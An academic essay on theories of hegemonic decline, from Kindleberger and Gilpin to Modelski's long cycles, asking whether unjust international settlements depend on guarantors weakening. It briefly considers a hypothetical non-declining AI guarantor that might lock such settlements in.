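# Hegemonic decline and the revision of unjust orders

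## Guarantors, unjust settlements and the argument from decline

Hegemonic decline is the process by which a leading state loses the wealth, force or standing that let it lead. Scholars of international relations have studied it mostly to explain wars between great powers and swings in world trade, but it also bears on justice. Leading states have upheld many arrangements that wronged the people under them, such as colonies, extorted treaties and inferior legal ranks, and many of these ended around the time the state behind them was losing power. One interpretation is that the decline made the change possible. If so, a power that never declined would be worse for the people its order wronged than any past empire. This matters for artificial intelligence because a sufficiently capable AI system might enforce rules between communities without ever losing ground to rivals, whereas every leading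 state so far has eventually lost ground.

### Order, guarantor, hegemon, settlement

An order is the set of rules, borders, ranks and rights that regulates relations among political communities at a given time. The European powers made one at the Congress of Vienna in 1814–15, after Napoleon's defeat, and it covered matters ranging from the frontiers of Prussia to the precedence of ambassadors.

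Realists, who explain world politics by power, disagree about where orders come from. In *Power, Order, and Change in World Politics*, Ikenberry contrasts two realist accounts. For Kenneth Waltz, order results from states balancing against one another, and no state rules the system. For Robert Gilpin, strong states rule the system, writing the rules to suit themselves after a great war and then running the order they have made. The argument from decline depends on something like Gilpin's account, in which there are ruling states whose weakening could affect the order.

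A guarantor is the power whose force and resources uphold an order or a particular arrangement within it. Britain was one of the guarantors of Belgium's neutrality under an 1839 treaty and went to war in 1914 when German troops crossed the Belgian border.

A hegemon is a state strong enough to lead the whole system of states and set most of its rules without annexing the others. After 1945, the United States led the making of trade and monetary rules that France and Canada followed while still governing themselves. An empire governs other countries, as Britain did in India, where British officials collected the taxes and commanded the army until 1947. A state can be both at once, as Britain was in the nineteenth century, so when such a state declines, there is reason to ask which role was failing.

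A settlement is a particular allocation of territory, rights or status within an order, such as a peace treaty, a colony or a legal status. The 1842 Treaty of Nanking, for example, ceded Hong Kong Island to Britain and opened five Chinese ports to British trade. Revision means any change to a settlement, for better or worse.

### Does an order need one strong state?

The best-known argument that a stable world economy needs a guarantor came out of economic history. In *The World in Depression* (1973), Charles Kindleberger, an MIT economist who had worked on the Marshall Plan, asked why the slump of 1929 went so deep and lasted so long. According to Eichengreen and DeLong's *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, he answered that no country was steadying the world economy any more. That role involved keeping a market open for goods that other countries were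 desperate to sell, making long-term loans abroad when times were bad, and supplying cash in a panic. Britain had filled it up to 1913, but by 1929, Kindleberger wrote, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't".

Kindleberger's book centres on the financial crisis of 1931, which began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial hub. German banks held deposits there, and London's merchant banks had lent to German banks, so the crisis spread to Berlin and then to London and New York. No government or central bank stopped it. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs "a stabilizer, one stabilizer", a phrase that Cohen (2008) quotes in an epigraph in *A Really Big Question*.

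The usual argument for a single, large guarantor treats stability as a public good, which benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay. In a simple example with made-up numbers, steadying the system costs 20 and saves the world 100 in losses, and countries benefit in proportion to their size. A country with a hundredth of the world economy would get back only 1 for its 20, so it waits for somebody else to act. A country with a quarter of the world economy would get back 25, so it pays the whole cost out of self-interest, even if the others contribute nothing. If its share slips to 15 percent, it would be paying 20 to get 15, and it stops. In general, a country with share *s* of a total benefit *B* will pay the cost *C* alone only if *sB* > *C*. Relative decline is a fall in a power's share of total capabilities, so a hegemon can drop below this threshold while its own economy and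 forces are still growing.

Krasner (1976) argued in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* that free trade needs a hegemon both to begin and to continue, a strong form of the core claim of hegemonic stability theory.

By the same arithmetic, however, two countries with 15 percent each get back 30 between them and could split the 20. That depends on whether states can strike bargains and hold each other to them. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) objects that the theory has to assume they cannot. Without that assumption, a small group of large states may be able to take over the hegemon's role. In one case in his formal models, the hegemon's decline leaves the world better off in total, and with a fairer distribution, than when the hegemon was at its strongest.

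Snidal also distinguishes two kinds of leadership that the theory tends to conflate. A benevolent hegemon supplies the resources to maintain an order that benefits other states, while a coercive hegemon makes those states contribute and may well decide what their contributions support. States under a coercive hegemon have much less reason to regret its decline.

In *After Hegemony*, written when the American lead had already shrunk from its height in the 1950s, Keohane (1984) replies with an argument about institutions. He studies international regimes, which are the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge in an area such as trade or money. Regimes are hard to build, and it may take a hegemon or a sudden crisis to start one. Once a regime is running, officials know their counterparts, information circulates, and a breach on one issue can hurt a government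 on others. A government that wants to put quotas on imported nuts and bolts must consider that foreign markets may then close to its semiconductors. A regime is therefore easier to maintain than to create. Keohane draws a parallel with Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among a few large firms, in which cooperation settles at either a high or a low level and it takes a substantial shock to move the group from either level to the other.

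Keohane could point to an encouraging but short record. The United States itself broke the Bretton Woods monetary rules in August 1971, but trade did not collapse. The volume of industrial countries' exports fell only in the recessions of 1975 and 1982–83, and much of the new protection took the form of "voluntary" export restraints, which got round the trade rules without openly breaking them. This evidence covers little more than a decade, however, and Keohane himself predicted only a long lag between the hegemon's decline and the disruption of its regimes.

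He also does not claim that what lasts is good. He writes that regimes can serve narrow interests and can persist even when every member would prefer a somewhat different mix of rules. This poses a problem for the argument from decline, because if inertia can preserve a tariff agreement after the hegemon fades, perhaps it can preserve a bad border too.

### What the treaty record adds

*Hegemonic Globalization* (Broner, Martin and colleagues, 2025) adds a formal model and two centuries of data to the old theory. It uses "hegemon" more loosely than the definition above, to mean any leading power that others imitate or obey, so there can be several at once.

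In the model, each country's place on a circle represents the policy it would choose if left alone. Two countries trade more easily the closer their policies are. A country loses α for each unit of distance it moves away from its favourite policy, and gains β*T* times a partner's size for each unit it moves closer to that partner. The small countries have a combined size of 1, and the hegemon has size η.

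If every country starts by following its own taste, the small countries lie evenly around the circle. A country that moves towards the hegemon then gets closer to some of them and further from just as many, so only the hegemon's pull affects its choice, and staying put is best as long as η ≤ α/β*T*. If every country has already aligned with the hegemon, one that left would move away from the hegemon and all the others, so nobody leaves as long as η + 1 ≥ α/β*T*. If α/β*T* is 1.5, a hegemon smaller than 0.5 cannot keep the countries aligned, one larger than 1.5 always aligns them, and in between either outcome can sustain itself. That middle range looks a lot like Keohane's gap between keeping a regime and creating one, although in the model chance decides the outcome, regardless of what came before.

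In the model, countries whose tastes lie furthest from the hegemon's can be worse off in the aligned world than in the fragmented one, yet they join without being threatened because everyone else has. With the same ratio of 1.5, this happens to the furthest country for any hegemon of size between 0.5 and 1. When Broner and colleagues let the hegemon threaten to cut off trade, alignment can go so far that it lowers welfare for the world as a whole.

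The researchers assembled 76,849 treaties signed between 1800 and 2020. They then compared each country's share of the treaties signed in a decade with its power, holding constant its economic and demographic weight and any fixed differences between countries and between periods. A country counted as a hegemon if it held more than 10 percent of world power on an index that combines military, economic, technological, demographic and diplomatic indicators. Hegemons' share of new treaties was 5.3 percentage points larger than otherwise expected. The difference was 7.6 points when the researchers instead used historical narratives to code Britain as hegemon until the 1910s and the United States from the 1940s. These differences are big, since even the largest powers sign only 10 to 25 percent of the world's treaties in a decade.

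In a second set of estimates, 1 percent more treaties between two countries over the previous twenty years went with 0.255 percent more trade between them. The estimate drops to 0.102 percent after controlling for everything about each pair of countries that stays fixed over time. Future treaties did not predict present trade, which is some evidence against the idea that trade simply leads to treaties, but Broner and colleagues claim only a correlation.

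The first estimate matters most here. It shows that powerful states sign a great many treaties, but not what happens to those treaties when the powerful state weakens. The closest evidence in the data is a steep fall in new treaties after 2001, while the American lead over the next country on the power index shrank from a peak of about 400 percent to under 100 percent in 2022. Broner and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of a more multipolar world. They may be right, but this is a single episode, and after signing some sixty thousand treaties since 1945, countries may also have had fewer left to sign.

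### When is a settlement unjust?

Hegemonic stability theory is about whether an order holds, which Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, separated from whether it deserves to hold in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He defined order as a pattern of activity that sustains the basic goals of a society. For the society of states, these goals include the survival of the state system, the independence of its members, peace, limits on violence, the keeping of promises and stable possession. An order can meet these goals even if states acquired their possessions unfairly.

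Bull distinguished three kinds of justice, which were fairness between states, the rights of individual human beings, and the good of humanity as a whole. A demand for one can conflict with another, as well as with order. In his account, conservatives and revolutionaries agree that order and justice conflict, but conservatives put order first and revolutionaries put justice first. Liberals, he thought, tended to deny that the conflict was deep. Bull himself held that people need some order before they can have most other good things, but that order does not always take priority, so whether a just change is worth a risk to order depends on the case.

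To use the idea one needs a test. A settlement is unjust, in the working sense adopted here, if it meets all of these conditions:

- outsiders imposed it on people who had no say in it;
- it denies those people's basic interests;
- a guarantor keeps it in place by force or the threat of force.

Colonial Kenya is a clear case of an unjust settlement. The British government reserved much of the best farmland for European settlers, and the colonial police enforced the boundary. The Africans who had farmed and grazed livestock there had no vote on the matter, and many lost their livelihoods.

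Others are less clear, and each condition is open to dispute. Whether people had a say is unclear if their ruler signed for them. China's envoys did sign at Nanking, but with British warships in the river. Basic interests surely include safety, food and a home, but reasonable people disagree about whether they include equal rank for a people who are otherwise secure and prosperous. Many anti-colonial movements would have said they do. The condition about force is harder to apply than it looks. David Lake, whose argument Ikenberry summarises, holds that open coercion is rare in world politics and that most compliance rests on authority, which weaker states accept as more or less legitimate. But a threat may keep people quiet even if nobody ever has to carry it out. By contrast, the far-off country in the model of Broner and colleagues gives up something it values without being threatened,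 and the test does not count its situation as unjust.

The passage of time also complicates the test. After the Second World War the Allies moved Poland's border west, and about twelve million Germans fled or were driven out of Poland and other parts of eastern Europe. Those who lost their homes had no say, and Soviet power upheld the new border, so on its face the settlement meets the test. Eighty years later, most people living in the land Poland gained were born there, and undoing the settlement would wrong them in much the same way. The test can therefore show that a settlement was unjust when it was made, but deciding what would now put it right requires further argument.

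### The keeper and the argument

The keeper is a hypothetical guarantor that is a superintelligent AI rather than a state. It would be far better than the best human experts at practically every kind of thinking, and would enforce fixed rules between otherwise self-governing communities. It would stop invasions and hold the communities to their borders and treaties, but leave taxes, schools and religion to them. In that respect it resembles a hegemon more than an empire. Nobody has built such an AI or knows whether it could work as described.

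With the keeper in place, the argument from decline runs as follows.

1. Every past guarantor of an order weakened in time.
2. Guarantors upheld unjust settlements.
3. Those settlements came up for revision because their guarantor weakened, and would otherwise have stood.
4. A keeper would not weaken.
5. Nothing else would do the work under a keeper that weakness did before.

So an unjust settlement under a keeper would stand.

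The conclusion is that if a keeper began with any unjust settlements, they would last. It leaves open whether there would be any, and how many. Writers on AI call this sort of outcome lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain than before.

A single guarantor that kept its strength indefinitely would refute the claim that all guarantors weaken. Powers that are still standing could weaken later, so they can't yet count as evidence for or against the claim. If any dip in a power's share counts as weakening, the claim is true of nearly every power and has very little content. The argument works only if the weakening is large enough to affect what the guarantor could enforce.

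The claim is only that guarantors upheld some unjust settlements, so a few decent ones could not disprove it. A critic would have to show that the unjust settlements did not depend on the guarantor. Perhaps local landowners or settlers would have kept them going without help from abroad.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about why those settlements came up for revision, which can be called the release-valve claim. It is hard to test because it concerns what would have happened if the guarantor had not weakened. If every guarantor weakens eventually, any settlement that lasts long enough will change after some weakening, whatever the true cause, so timing alone proves little. A settlement that a guarantor gave up at full strength, because of a campaign at home or a change of mind, would be a direct counterexample. So would evidence that resistance had made a settlement too burdensome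 to maintain even for a guarantor that was not losing ground elsewhere. Settlements that outlived their guarantor would instead show that weakness is not enough by itself to bring about revision. The claim is also hard to test during a power transition, the period in which a rising state catches up with and overtakes the leading one, because a settlement may fall because the rising state wants it gone rather than because the old guarantor can no longer defend it.

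Anyone arguing that a software guarantor would weaken would need to identify a specific way it could fail, such as accumulated errors, a rival system, or the loss of the machines or human cooperation it depends on. Pointing out that everything has failed so far would not be enough, because the reasons states decline may not apply to software.

The argument from decline would fail if there were even one other reliable way to revise unjust settlements. The obvious candidate is peaceful change, in which a settlement is revised by an agreed procedure, such as an amendment rule, a court or a vote by the people concerned, instead of by war or collapse. The wronged party would have to be able to start the procedure without the beneficiaries simply blocking it, and the guarantor would have to enforce the outcome.

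## Gilpin's account of how dominant powers decline

The argument from decline starts from the claim that every past guarantor weakened in time. A list of fallen empires supports that claim, but it does not explain why they fell or show whether another guarantor would. The best-known explanation is in Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). Gilpin, a political scientist at Princeton, argued that leading a system of states gets more expensive over time, while the advantages that made a state the leader spread to its rivals.

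Gilpin borrowed his method from economics. He treated governments as if they weighed the costs and benefits of changing the international system, while admitting that real decisions are messier. He offered his conclusions as plausible generalisations from history and did not claim to have tested them. When he called something a law, he meant a tendency that other developments might counteract.

### The five propositions

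The account rests on five propositions, which Gilpin calls assumptions:

1. An international system is stable if no state believes it would profit from trying to change it.
2. A state will try to change the system if it expects the benefits to exceed the costs.
3. It will go on expanding its territory, political control or economic reach until the next step would cost at least as much as it brings in.
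4. From then on, the cost of upholding the status quo tends to rise faster than the means to pay for it.
5. If nobody resolves the resulting imbalance, the system changes, and a new equilibrium forms that reflects the new distribution of power.

Gilpin uses "power" to mean only military, economic and technological capabilities. Morale and leadership matter too, but he leaves them out because nobody can measure them well.

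Although the first proposition mentions every state, Gilpin goes on to say that a system is in equilibrium when its *more powerful* states are satisfied with it. A stable order can therefore include an unjust settlement, because the weak states and colonised peoples who may detest it could not bear the losses that changing it would bring them.

Gilpin also writes that if the main states' interests and relative power never changed, the system would stay in equilibrium indefinitely. That comes close to the release-valve claim, although he is writing about whole orders, not particular settlements.

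### Why expansion stops

A rising state starts with some advantage over its neighbours, such as better weapons or a more productive economy. Expansion brings in revenue, and the revenue pays for more expansion. Later gains tend to be farther away and harder to hold, so growth slows and then stops, and the state's size over time follows an S-shaped curve.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a kingdom annexes provinces one at a time. The first yields 10 in taxes and costs 2 to garrison, the second yields 8 and costs 4, and the third yields 6 and costs 6. The kingdom then has no reason to expand further, but it still collects 24 and spends only 12. If garrison costs rise by half, its surplus falls from 12 to 6, and the third province loses money.

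In the agrarian empires that dominated most of recorded history, wealth came mainly from land and from taxes on long-distance trade, so a state that wanted to grow usually had to conquer. Modern leading states have relied more on industry, trade and foreign investment. Gilpin thought both kinds of state followed the same curve, but that modern ones moved along it much faster. The Byzantine and Chinese empires lasted about a thousand years, and Britain's lead lasted about a century. He thought the American lead was already under severe strain after a few decades.

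A large state has more resources, but it also contains more regions that might do better alone. Old empires were especially vulnerable to secession because they won the loyalty of only a small fraction of the people they ruled.

### The internal causes of decline

Gilpin divides a country's income between protection, consumption and investment. Protection covers the armed forces and the enforcement of property rights. Consumption includes household spending and the government's non-military spending, and investment is spending that makes the economy more productive. He argues that as a society ages, protection and consumption take a growing share of income. Investment shrinks, growth slows, and further protection and consumption become harder to fund.

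Consumption rises in rich societies because ordinary citizens come to want what the elite already has, and governments try to provide some of it, such as bread and circuses in Rome or medical care and pensions today. Gilpin draws on the economic historian Carlo Cipolla, who found heavy taxation in the late stages of several empires. In Spain, the yield of two major taxes rose more than fivefold between 1504 and 1596, although much of that increase was due to inflation, since prices more than trebled.

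Military costs rise partly because the most effective weapons and methods tend to become more expensive. Affluence also makes soldiers harder to recruit, since people with comfortable civilian lives want more pay to serve. The Romans eventually hired mercenaries to defend their frontiers.

Growth slows because the boost from any one innovation eventually runs out, and the next cluster of innovations may appear in another country. A mature economy also shifts from manufacturing into services, where productivity usually rises more slowly. Gilpin adds that prosperity can weaken people's commitment to the common good, though he warns scholars not to take every lament about moral decay at face value. This is the vaguest of his causes and seems hard to measure, but one part of it matters here. He thinks a dominant people may come to see its privileges as natural, and then refuse to share them or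 to pay for their defence.

Gilpin uses the Dutch Republic to show how these pressures combine. In the mid-seventeenth century it led Europe in finance and industry. As its enemies multiplied, it raised land taxes to pay for fleets and armies. Food prices rose, workers demanded higher wages, and Dutch goods became less competitive. Britain overtook the Republic, although the Dutch did not become poorer in absolute terms.

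In a first illustration, a leading state spends 5 percent of its income on enforcing an order. Its economy grows by 1.5 percent a year, while the cost of enforcement grows by 3 percent. The share of income going to enforcement is therefore multiplied by 1.03/1.015, or about 1.0148, each year, and doubles to 10 percent in about 47 years. Income has also doubled by then, so the state has nearly twice as much left after paying for enforcement as it had at the start. But if it is committed to keeping consumption at 80 percent of income, investment has to fall from 15 percent of income to 10. If the economy grew by only 1 percent a year, enforcement's share would double in about 35 years.

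The result depends entirely on the gap between the two growth rates, which is not constant. Gilpin concedes that the cost of protection has taken a smaller share of national income in modern times than before, even though weapons have become far more destructive. This weakens his claim about military costs, so for modern states his argument has to rest more on consumption, slowing growth and the rise of competitors.

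### The external causes

A dominant state's techniques spread to other states. Latecomers can copy these methods instead of developing their own, and they have fewer old factories and established interests standing in the way. Germanic tribes learned Roman ways of fighting, and the Mongols acquired Chinese metallurgy before they conquered China. Gilpin thinks states on the edge of a system often do best, because they are close enough to learn from the dominant state and far enough away to stay out of the wars at the centre. Macedon, Rome and the nineteenth-century United States were all in this position.

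Allies add to the leader's costs by leaving it to pay for most of the public goods they share, the free-rider problem described in hegemonic stability theory. Athens complained about its ungrateful allies in the fifth century BC. Britain tried to make its American colonists pay more towards their own defence, and the dispute led to revolution.

Rivals make it more expensive for a dominant power to keep its position. After 1945 the United States could pay for its position with a large trade surplus and much of the world's gold. Europe and Japan then recovered and cut into the surplus, while Soviet military growth raised the cost of containing the Soviet Union. By 1959 the trade surplus no longer covered American commitments abroad. Gilpin quotes an estimate by Harold and Margaret Sprout that American influence in the mid-twentieth century cost 50 to 100 times as much as British influence had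 in the 1860s. The estimate is adjusted for inflation but not for the much greater size of the American economy, so it overstates how much heavier the burden was.

In a second illustration, a leader's economy grows by 1.5 percent a year, while a challenger starts with 40 percent of the leader's output and grows by 4 percent. The challenger's output rises by about 2.46 percent a year relative to the leader's (1.04/1.015 ≈ 1.0246), so it catches up in about 38 years. By then the leader is 75 percent richer than at the start, but its share of the two countries' combined output has fallen from 71 percent to half. The date is very sensitive to the challenger's growth rate. At 3 percent a year, catching up takes about 62 years. Challengers often slow down as they mature, for the reasons Gilpin gives for leaders, so projections from current growth rates tend to put the date too early.

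Rising enforcement costs and the faster growth of a rival can each weaken a dominant state's position without the other. Gilpin's account combines them because a stronger rival usually forces the dominant state to spend more on defence.

### Disequilibrium

Power can shift while the rest of the order stays as it was. Borders, spheres of influence and trade rules still favour the states that were strongest at the last major settlement. So does prestige, which Gilpin defines as a reputation for power, especially military power. Prestige lets a state get its way without fighting, because weaker states expect to lose and so give in. But reputations lag behind capabilities, so a government may go on giving orders it could no longer enforce.

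He calls this mismatch disequilibrium. The leader struggles to fund the existing order, while the challenger can change it more easily than before. Neither can be sure how large the mismatch is, because wealth and troop numbers do not determine who would win a war. Gilpin follows the economist Ralph Hawtrey, who thought a country will fight when it believes its prestige falls short of its real strength.

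### What a declining power can do

The leader can try to restore the balance by raising more revenue. It can raise taxes at home or demand more tribute from abroad, but both provoke resistance. Athens's allies revolted against its demands, and the French monarchy's attempt to raise taxes helped bring on the Revolution. Inflation spreads the burden less visibly, but it only works for a while. Gilpin thinks the best solution is to become more productive, as imperial China did for centuries. That usually means reforming institutions that benefit powerful people, who tend to block the reforms.

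The alternative is to cut costs. The leader can strike first, while it still has the military advantage. Gilpin reads Thucydides as saying that Sparta went to war with Athens for this reason. The leader can also expand to a frontier that is easier to defend, as Rome did in its later conquests, but the new territory may become another burden.

A declining power can also retrench, or reduce its commitments, by withdrawing from exposed positions, bringing in allies to share the work, or making concessions to the rising power. Any of these can look like weakness, which may lead allies to seek a new protector and rivals to press harder. Gilpin therefore calls retrenchment hazardous and says that declining powers seldom choose it.

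Gilpin's main example of success is Britain before the First World War. In the 1890s it settled a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana on terms the United States wanted, in effect accepting American primacy in the Caribbean. It allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. These agreements freed British forces to face Germany. But Britain could not reach a similar agreement with Germany, because each government thought its security depended on the naval balance and neither trusted the other enough to give way.

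### Why hegemonic war was the usual outcome

A hegemonic war is a war over which state or states will govern the system. It pits the leading power against its challenger and draws in most of the other states, and the combatants accept few limits on how they fight. Gilpin counts the Peloponnesian War, the Second Punic War, the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the two world wars. Unlike George Modelski, he does not claim that such wars come at regular intervals.

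Gilpin argues that the danger of war grows when states have run out of room to expand, so that one can gain only at another's expense. It grows further when the dominant state's government expects its position to worsen and would rather fight now than later. Once a crisis starts, the participants can lose control of it, and the war that follows is often much larger than they expected.

Gilpin also describes a problem of timing, which he takes from the British historian E. H. Carr. While the challenger is weak, the leader has little reason to concede anything. By the time the challenger is strong enough to insist, it wants more than it would once have accepted, and the leader fears that each concession will invite another demand. Carr thought this had happened with Germany after 1919. Britain and France saw little need to meet even its legitimate complaints while it was disarmed. When they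 did offer concessions, Hitler's Germany took them as signs of weakness.

Gilpin thought peaceful change was possible. States often adjust particular rules or borders without fighting, and in the 1970s the oil-exporting countries took control of the petroleum market from mostly Western companies without provoking a war. But he could not find a dominant power that had willingly handed over leadership of the whole system to avoid war. This suggests that a settlement is more likely to be revised peacefully if the leading power does not think its own position is at stake.

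### Revision in favour of the newly strong

In this account, the rules change because states that have gained power want different rules and can now get them. Whether the old rules were unjust does not affect the outcome. Gilpin says in a footnote that his concept of legitimacy "has very little to do with the justice of the system". He adds that states seek justice for themselves but very rarely try to make the system just for everyone.

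So the account supports only part of the argument from decline. It gives a reason why a guarantor's weakening would reopen a settlement, but no reason to think that the people wronged by that settlement would benefit. Britain's retrenchment led to revision, but other empires collected most of the gains. Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan suited Japan, which made Korea a protectorate three years later and annexed it in 1910. The 1907 agreement divided Persia into British and Russian zones of influence without the Persians' consent.

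Hegemonic wars have had equally mixed results. Gilpin's examples of victors remaking the losers include Rome's destruction of Carthage and the American democratisation of Japan and West Germany. His theory explains why Rome and the United States could decide the losers' fate, but their decisions depended on what each wanted.

Injustice might still matter indirectly, through cost. In the example of the three provinces, a kingdom that needs to save money gives up the province that costs most relative to what it pays, which need not be the one it treats worst. But if mistreated people rebel or refuse to pay taxes, their province costs more relative to what it pays, and the kingdom has more reason to give it up. This fits Gilpin's weighing of costs and benefits, and it gives mistreated people a way to bring about revision themselves. It doesn't help people who are too closely controlled to resist,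 since holding them down may cost little.

### What later scholars kept and rejected

The strongest point in Gilpin's favour is that he tried to explain why one international order gives way to another. Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics*, the more influential realist book of the period, mainly explains why a system of competing states persists. Wohlforth (2014), in *Hegemonic decline and hegemonic war revisited*, defends this core of Gilpin's theory. He observes that most scholars have given up looking for a simple link between the distribution of power and war, but Gilpin claimed only a conditional one. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people debating American decline again asked whether the power underlying an order had shifted.

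Wohlforth is much less convinced that hegemony causes its own decline. In Ikenberry's summary, he argues that scholars have often failed to separate the effects of leading from other things that happen to leaders. For example, a challenger that industrialises may catch up whether or not the leader maintains overseas bases. Wohlforth finds that few of the proposed mechanisms stem from being a hegemon, and that those few have weak support. More recent research suggests that a hegemon can even use its position to slow its decline, so he warns against giving that position up hastily.

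If he is right, every guarantor may still have weakened, but more because of its surroundings than because guaranteeing an order is self-defeating. How long a guarantor lasts would then depend mostly on whether other states can catch up. The criticism applies less to the second illustration than to the first, since a challenger only has to grow faster to overtake the guarantor.

Buzan (2014), in *Brilliant but now wrong*, makes a more basic objection. He admires Gilpin for attempting a theory of change and for combining world history with economics. But in his view the book is a product of the late Cold War, preoccupied with American decline, and Gilpin assumed that the nature of international relations had not changed for millennia. That assumption excluded deeper kinds of change from the analysis and left only an apparently endless cycle of rising powers and great wars.

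Gilpin anticipated this objection but concluded that nuclear weapons, economic interdependence and a growing global society had not transformed world politics. He granted that such a transformation would invalidate his model, so Buzan's criticism is serious. It also bears directly on the release-valve claim. If what governments and publics will tolerate can change permanently, a settlement might become unacceptable while its guarantor is still strong, which Gilpin's theory barely allows for.

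Events also went against Gilpin's expectations about his own time. He treated the Soviet Union as the main rising challenger to a declining United States, but it lost its hold on eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up in 1991, without a hegemonic war. A defender can reply that he misjudged which superpower was in trouble, and that a declining challenger has good reason to retrench. Even so, he had presented retrenchment as rare, and one of the world's two strongest states had just retrenched on an enormous scale.

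Statistical comparisons suggest that this was not an isolated case. In *Graceful Decline*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared eighteen cases of acute relative decline since 1870 and found that great powers retrenched frequently and often benefited. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a policy brief on the same research, reports that most of the declining powers chose retrenchment and were markedly more successful than those that tried something else. The retrenching powers typically cut military spending and personnel, shifted burdens to allies and avoided militarised disputes. MacDonald and Parent's later book covers sixteen cases and, according to Defense One (2018), also finds that most states retrenched promptly and in proportion to their decline.

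These findings count heavily against Gilpin's view that declining powers seldom retrench, but less against his view of hegemonic war. The book's cases include mid-level powers as well as hegemons, and a second-rank state can accept a lower position without giving up leadership of the system. The better results of states that retrenched are also hard to interpret, because states with patient rivals and capable allies may have found it easier to retrench. *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012) disputes how risky or beneficial retrenchment is.

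MacDonald and Parent report that a state's rate of decline can explain both how far it retrenches and what form its retrenchment takes, and that earlier explanations gave too much weight to democracy, bureaucracies and interest groups. The link between the rate of decline and retrenchment is the most useful finding for the release-valve claim, because one would not expect it if weakness had little to do with giving up commitments. But a commitment can be a naval base or an alliance as well as a colony, so the link does not show that unjust settlements in particular came up for revision.

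A settlement also may not end when its guarantor steps back, because a state that shifts a burden to an ally may be finding a new guarantor. MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, argue that the United States can reduce its role in the region partly because capable states there could take over some of the work. That may well be sensible for Washington, but those states could use the same power to preserve an existing settlement. Its opponents would then face a different guarantor, perhaps one that is growing stronger.

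## Whether decline comes in regular cycles

Gilpin did not think that wars over leadership came at regular intervals, but George Modelski, a political scientist at the University of Washington, thought they came about once a century. If Modelski was right, the claim that every guarantor weakens rests on a regular pattern as well as a list of fallen powers, and that pattern can be used to predict roughly when the next one will fall. People living under an unjust settlement could also expect the international order to be challenged every few generations.

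### Modelski's long cycle

Modelski (1978), in *The Long Cycle of Global Politics and the Nation-State*, defined a cycle as a pattern in which a system keeps returning to an earlier state, regularly enough that one could in principle predict the next return. He thought the succession of "world powers", the states that led in managing relations between continents, followed such a pattern. He counted four since about 1500: Portugal, the Dutch Republic, Britain (twice) and the United States.

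Each term starts with a global war, in which two coalitions fight over who will lead. The leader of the winning side becomes the world power and sets new rules while its influence is at its peak. Then comes delegitimation, when other states begin to question its leadership, and after that deconcentration, when its share of world power shrinks and new alliances form. Rasler and Thompson, in *Global War and the Political Economy of Structural Change*, give these dates:

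| World power | Global war | World power phase | Delegitimation | Deconcentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 1494–1516 | 1516–1540 | 1540–1560 | 1560–1580 |
| Netherlands | 1580–1609 | 1609–1640 | 1640–1660 | 1660–1688 |
| Britain, first term | 1688–1714 | 1714–1740 | 1740–1763 | 1763–1792 |
| Britain, second term | 1792–1815 | 1815–1850 | 1850–1873 | 1873–1914 |
| United States | 1914–1945 | 1945–1973 | 1973–2000 | 2000–2030 (projected) |

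Mandle (2025), in *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited*, explains the sequence through the demand for and supply of order. During a global war, states badly want order, but nobody can provide it. Afterwards they still want it, and the victor provides it. Once they feel safe, they want it less, but the leader keeps enforcing its rules, and opposition to them grows. Finally, the leader can no longer provide much order, or no longer wants to pay for it.

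Modelski and his colleague William Thompson measured power mainly by naval strength, since a state needed a navy to fight and trade across oceans. A state was a global power if it had at least a tenth of the world's naval strength and used it beyond its own region, and a world power if it had half. To measure naval strength, they counted armed ocean-going ships for the sixteenth century, ships of the line and then battleships for later periods, and aircraft carriers, nuclear attack submarines and sea-based warheads after 1945. Nine states have met the lower threshold since 1494, but Rasler and Thompson recognise only four as world powers.

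### Losing legitimacy before power

In this scheme, a leading state loses other states' consent before it loses strength. Modelski (1995), in *The Evolution of Global Politics*, argues that part of its authority comes from carrying out the programme on which its coalition won the war. Once it has done so, other states have less reason to follow it. By 1850 France no longer threatened Europe, so containing it was no longer much of a reason to accept the order made at Vienna. New problems had also appeared, many caused by industrialisation. Modelski suggests that writers such as Marx and Mill and politicians such as Lincoln and Bismarck shaped the debate about them.

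The naval figures are compatible with this. Britain still had more than half of the world's naval strength in several years between 1854 and 1890, well after Modelski's date for the start of its delegitimation. But he has no comparable series for legitimacy, and other scholars can date the phase very differently. Mandle illustrates Britain's delegitimation with events from the Crimean War to the Boer War, roughly 1853 to 1902, which covers most of the period Modelski calls deconcentration.

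If the sequence is right, people openly dispute an order for twenty years or more while its guarantor can still enforce it. That period would be a good test of the release-valve claim. Settlements revised during those years would suggest that a loss of consent can be enough to bring about revision, while settlements that survived until the guarantor had weakened would suggest that it usually isn't. The cycle theorists have not run this test. They study who leads the system and say much less about what happens to particular colonies or borders.

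### Global war as a kind of election

Modelski compared the succession of world powers to changes of regime in a political system without regular elections, though he warned against equating the two. He develops the comparison in the 1995 article, where states compete for an informal office and build coalitions around rival programmes. A global war decides between the coalitions, and the result binds the whole system for a time. The winner enjoys a honeymoon period and serves a term, and Britain won a second term.

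This is the closest the cycle theorists come to the release-valve claim. Voters in a democracy can remove a government that is still strong because an election is due. The international system has no elections, so other states can't force a decision about who leads until the leading state has lost enough of its advantage for one of them to challenge it.

Global wars least resemble elections in who gets to vote. The leading states and their allies chose the sides and the programmes, while the people under colonial rule, who had the most to complain about, had no say. Rasler and Thompson add that the main challenger has never won. In all five global wars, the next leader was either the old leader or a state that had fought on the winning side, so no main challenger has established the order it wanted across the system.

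A change of leader may also leave the underlying settlements unchanged. Modelski thought world powers did a fairly narrow job, such as keeping shipping lanes open and suppressing piracy, and he noted that order never completely dissolved even during global wars. Goldstein (1988) writes in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* that when Britain took over from the Dutch around 1700, it mostly left the older colonial empires in place and took part of the profit from their trade, including Brazilian gold that came through Lisbon. The change of leader in 1688–1714 altered where some of this gold went, but it did not end the enslavement of the people who mined it.

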